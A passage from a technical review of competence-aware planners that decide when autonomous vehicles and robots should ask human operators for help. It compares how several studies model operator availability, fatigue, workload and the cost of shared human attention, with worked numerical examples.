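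When the systems had to learn their competence, the contextual CAS reached 100% level-optimality and the original CAS reached 78%. The original's average reward stopped improving by about episode 500. More feedback could not help the original much, because it averaged the responses of operators in different conditions.

Mahmud and colleagues also simulated a delivery vehicle with two operators. The local operator can give any kind of help but is free at each step with probability $0.5^d$, where $d$ is the demand from other vehicles. The remote operator is always free, but the connection switches between stable and unstable with probability 0.25 per step. This operator can approve actions and drive in easy conditions when the connection is stable, but can only approve actions, and does so less consistently, when it is unstable.

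The contextual CAS had the lowest average cost of the six planners on all eight delivery routes. Its cost was 1% to 19% below that of the original CAS, with the largest saving on the most expensive route (142.85 compared with 176.00). When the weather and time of day varied during learning, the original's level-optimality fell as low as 70%. When both stayed fixed, it reached 100%, but more slowly than the contextual CAS. In both cases, the original asked the operators for help about twice as often as the contextual CAS.

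In these simulations, the operators' availability depends on other vehicles or on the connection, not on what the planner asks of them. The results therefore show that a planner benefits from choosing when and whom to ask, but not whether it can keep an operator from becoming exhausted.

### Fatigue and frustration

The last autonomy level used is too coarse a record of a driver's growing fatigue or frustration. Basich and colleagues suggest improving on it by modelling the driver's state, as Costen and colleagues do. The state does not have to include the trip's whole history, as long as the driver's current condition summarises what matters about it.

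Suppose a manual manoeuvre has a human cost of 10 for a fresh driver and 20 for a tired one. Each manual manoeuvre makes a fresh driver tired with probability 0.25, and the driver cannot recover before the end of the trip. If the driver will have to make $k$ more manoeuvres later, adding one now raises the expected human cost by

$$10 + 10\,(1 - 0.75^k).$$

With four unavoidable manoeuvres ahead, this is about 16.8. A planner with this operator state would accept a detour that adds as much as 16.8 to spare a fresh driver the first manoeuvre, while a planner that always used 10 would refuse any detour that adds more than 10.

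The same structure can model frustration because $T_H$ depends on both the previous level and the chosen one. A designer could give each change of level a 10% chance of making a calm driver frustrated, and penalize help from a frustrated driver more heavily. The planner would then avoid unnecessary changes, especially early in a trip. The designer could also let a tired driver recover while the car drives unsupervised.

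Realistic probabilities are hard to find. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026), a study of people working with construction robots, reviews planners that account for fatigue. One combines physical exertion, mental exertion and posture, but even it has no empirical model of how people tire during work and recover during rest.

### The price of a larger state

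Mahmud and colleagues assume that the planner can always observe the operators' conditions. This is reasonable for a remote support centre, where software can record who is on a call and how good the connection is, but much less reasonable for tiredness or frustration. Their model can reproduce the stochastic-operator model only if the hidden profiles become visible, and Mahmud and colleagues leave hidden operator states to future work. For now, a designer must choose between a model with levels of autonomy and one that infers an operator's condition from the results of their work.

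Each added operator also multiplies the number of states. The delivery simulation has eight combinations of the local operator's status (free or busy), the connection (stable or unstable) and the operator currently in use, before counting weather, time and demand. Five operators with three conditions each would have $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Adding them to the overtaking simulation would raise its 1,350 state-action pairs to 328,050.

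If the five operators were interchangeable, the planner would only need to track how many were in each condition. There are 21 such combinations, which would give 28,350 pairs, but the planner could not then distinguish an expert from an apprentice.

A larger state also slows learning. The convergence theorem still holds, but only if the system keeps receiving feedback in every operator condition, including the rare ones.

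The autonomy profile $\kappa$ still depends only on the domain state and action. If an expert permits unsupervised driving at a junction, the permission still holds when an apprentice is on duty. $\kappa$ also cannot encode the rule against handing control to a drowsy driver unless the domain state includes drowsiness. Mahmud and colleagues mention that $\kappa$ could depend on the operators too but do not develop the idea.

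Handing over control is not a dependable fallback when the operator may be unavailable. If only the local operator can handle a junction and $d = 3$, the operator is free with probability $0.5^3 = 0.125$ at each step, so the vehicle waits eight steps on average. A proper policy still exists if waiting is safe, because the operator will eventually be free, but the planner has to include the expected wait in the cost of handing over.

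### Sharing a few people among many robots

A fleet's planner also has to account for how one robot's request for help reduces the help available to the others. *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) studies several robots that share one operator. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several AI agents whose questions go to the same person.

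Other recent work focuses on differences between people or on when to interrupt them. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (Genua, Boguslavskii and Li, 2026) divides a nursing robot's failures between a remote and a local operator. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) decides which images a classifier should pass to an expert who gradually tires. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains an exploring robot to choose when to alert its supervisor.

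These planners charge for human help in very different ways:

| Source | Charge for human help | What can differ or change about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Mahmud and colleagues | A cost that depends on the operator's condition and the fleet's demand | Observed condition |
| Costen and colleagues, 2024 | A fixed cost of 0.75 in the robot navigation test | Unknown skill, constant during a mission |
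| Wang and colleagues | Separate costs for interrupting the person and for the time an answer takes | Availability |
| Genua and colleagues | The operator's share of all repair time so far | Abilities, estimated from results |
| Zhang and colleagues | None, but limits on the number of cases for the expert | Accuracy, which depends on cases handled |
| Jiang and colleagues | A penalty for alerts that turn out to be unhelpful | Hidden level of expertise |

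In the 2024 system, each robot bids the improvement it expects from having the operator's help rather than working alone. The operator goes to the robot with the highest positive bid. If one robot would gain 6 from help and another would gain 4, the operator helps the first, and the fleet gives up at most the 4 that the second would have gained. The system calculates this opportunity cost from the robots' current situations. Mahmud and colleagues approximate it by scaling $\rho$ with the fleet's demand.

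Bidding avoids solving one large problem for the whole fleet. The joint planner that Costen and colleagues tested took 10.5 minutes per decision with two robots, and its run with three robots took about 193 minutes. They gave the bidding system two minutes per decision. They also added a bonus for requests that reveal the operator's skill, because the other robots can use that information. In a navigation task with four robots, the bidding system's average reward was −132, compared with −200 for an earlier method that assumes the operator's success rates are known. The earlier method was at a disadvantage because those rates were unknown in this test.

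Wang and colleagues prove that ranking each agent's request without considering the others is not always optimal. They measure the *pairwise price of shared attention*, the extra loss when two tasks share one person instead of having one each. Suppose two agents each need one answer, a person can answer one question per period, and the agents lose 3 and 1 per period of waiting. If each agent has its own person, both wait one period and the total loss is 4. If they share one, the agent that loses 3 should go first and the other waits two periods, so the total loss is 5 and the price of sharing is 1.

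With three or four tasks, a policy based on these pairwise costs had an average cost within 0.07% of the optimum across 864 simulated cases. A fleet of competence-aware vehicles could use a similar approximation in place of a joint state. But the person in this model never tires and always answers correctly, so the pairwise costs include only waiting, interruptions and answering time.

Zhang and colleagues model fatigue more simply, by storing the number of cases the expert has already handled. This number is always available because the system assigns the cases. In one of their simulated examples, the expert's accuracy starts at 0.8, rises to 0.95 after a warm-up and then falls towards 0.5. The planner can therefore save a difficult case for a fresh expert without observing tiredness. However, the count never falls during a session, so in the model an hour's break does not make the expert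 any less tired.

The workload penalty in Genua and colleagues' system is harder to defend as a measure of burden. An operator who has done three of the team's four minutes of repairs has the same workload share as one who has done three of its four hours, though the second is probably far more tired. The penalty can also favour the less able operator. The system scores operators by subtracting their workload share from the expected reward and multiplying the result by their ability. The reward is zero for a failure with no urgency, so two operators with workload shares of 0.5 and abilities of 1 and 0.5 would score −0.5 and −0.25, and the system would choose the second.

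Even so, the simulated team resolved 95% of failures in time, compared with 78% when the system assigned them at random. Random assignment is a weak baseline because the remote operator was much slower than the local one. The local operator always finished in time, so sending every failure to that person would have done better on this measure, but it would have left them with all the work.

A planner may also assign the wrong relative costs to an operator's time spent watching the robot and responding to its requests. Jiang and colleagues tested their system with 20 people who supervised a real four-legged robot while checking images of objects it had found. Their average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 51.5 when the robot never alerted them, 43.8 when it used a fixed rule to send alerts and 39.5 when it used the learned policy. The robot also explored the largest area with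 the learned policy, which sent about 11 alerts per session, compared with 17 for the fixed rule.

Participants found it tiring to keep checking the robot, and alerts let them concentrate on the images. The navigation simulation by Basich and colleagues uses the opposite ranking, with a human cost of 1 for supervising a manoeuvre and 2 for approving one. The study does not show that those figures are wrong for a car, because driving differs from checking images, but it gives designers a reason to measure the effort of supervision before assigning it the lower cost.

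There is even less evidence about larger teams. *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025), a survey, finds no study in its field that measures how different kinds of intervention affect an operator's mental load as the number of robots grows. Changes in workload may also matter, not just the amount. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) makes the cost of referring a task depend on how many the person already has, but warns that changes in workload can cause stress and fatigue. A planner that gives an operator nothing to do for an hour and then five urgent requests could therefore burden the operator more than one that spreads the same requests evenly, even if every request has the same human cost.
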